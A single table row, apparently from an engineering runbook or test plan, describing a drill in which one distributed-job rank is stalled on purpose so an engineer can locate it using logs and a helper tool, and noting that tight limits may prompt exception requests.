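| Stall one rank deliberately and ask an engineer to find it | The engineer finds it with the logs and the helper | The limits are too tight, so engineers will keep asking for exceptions |
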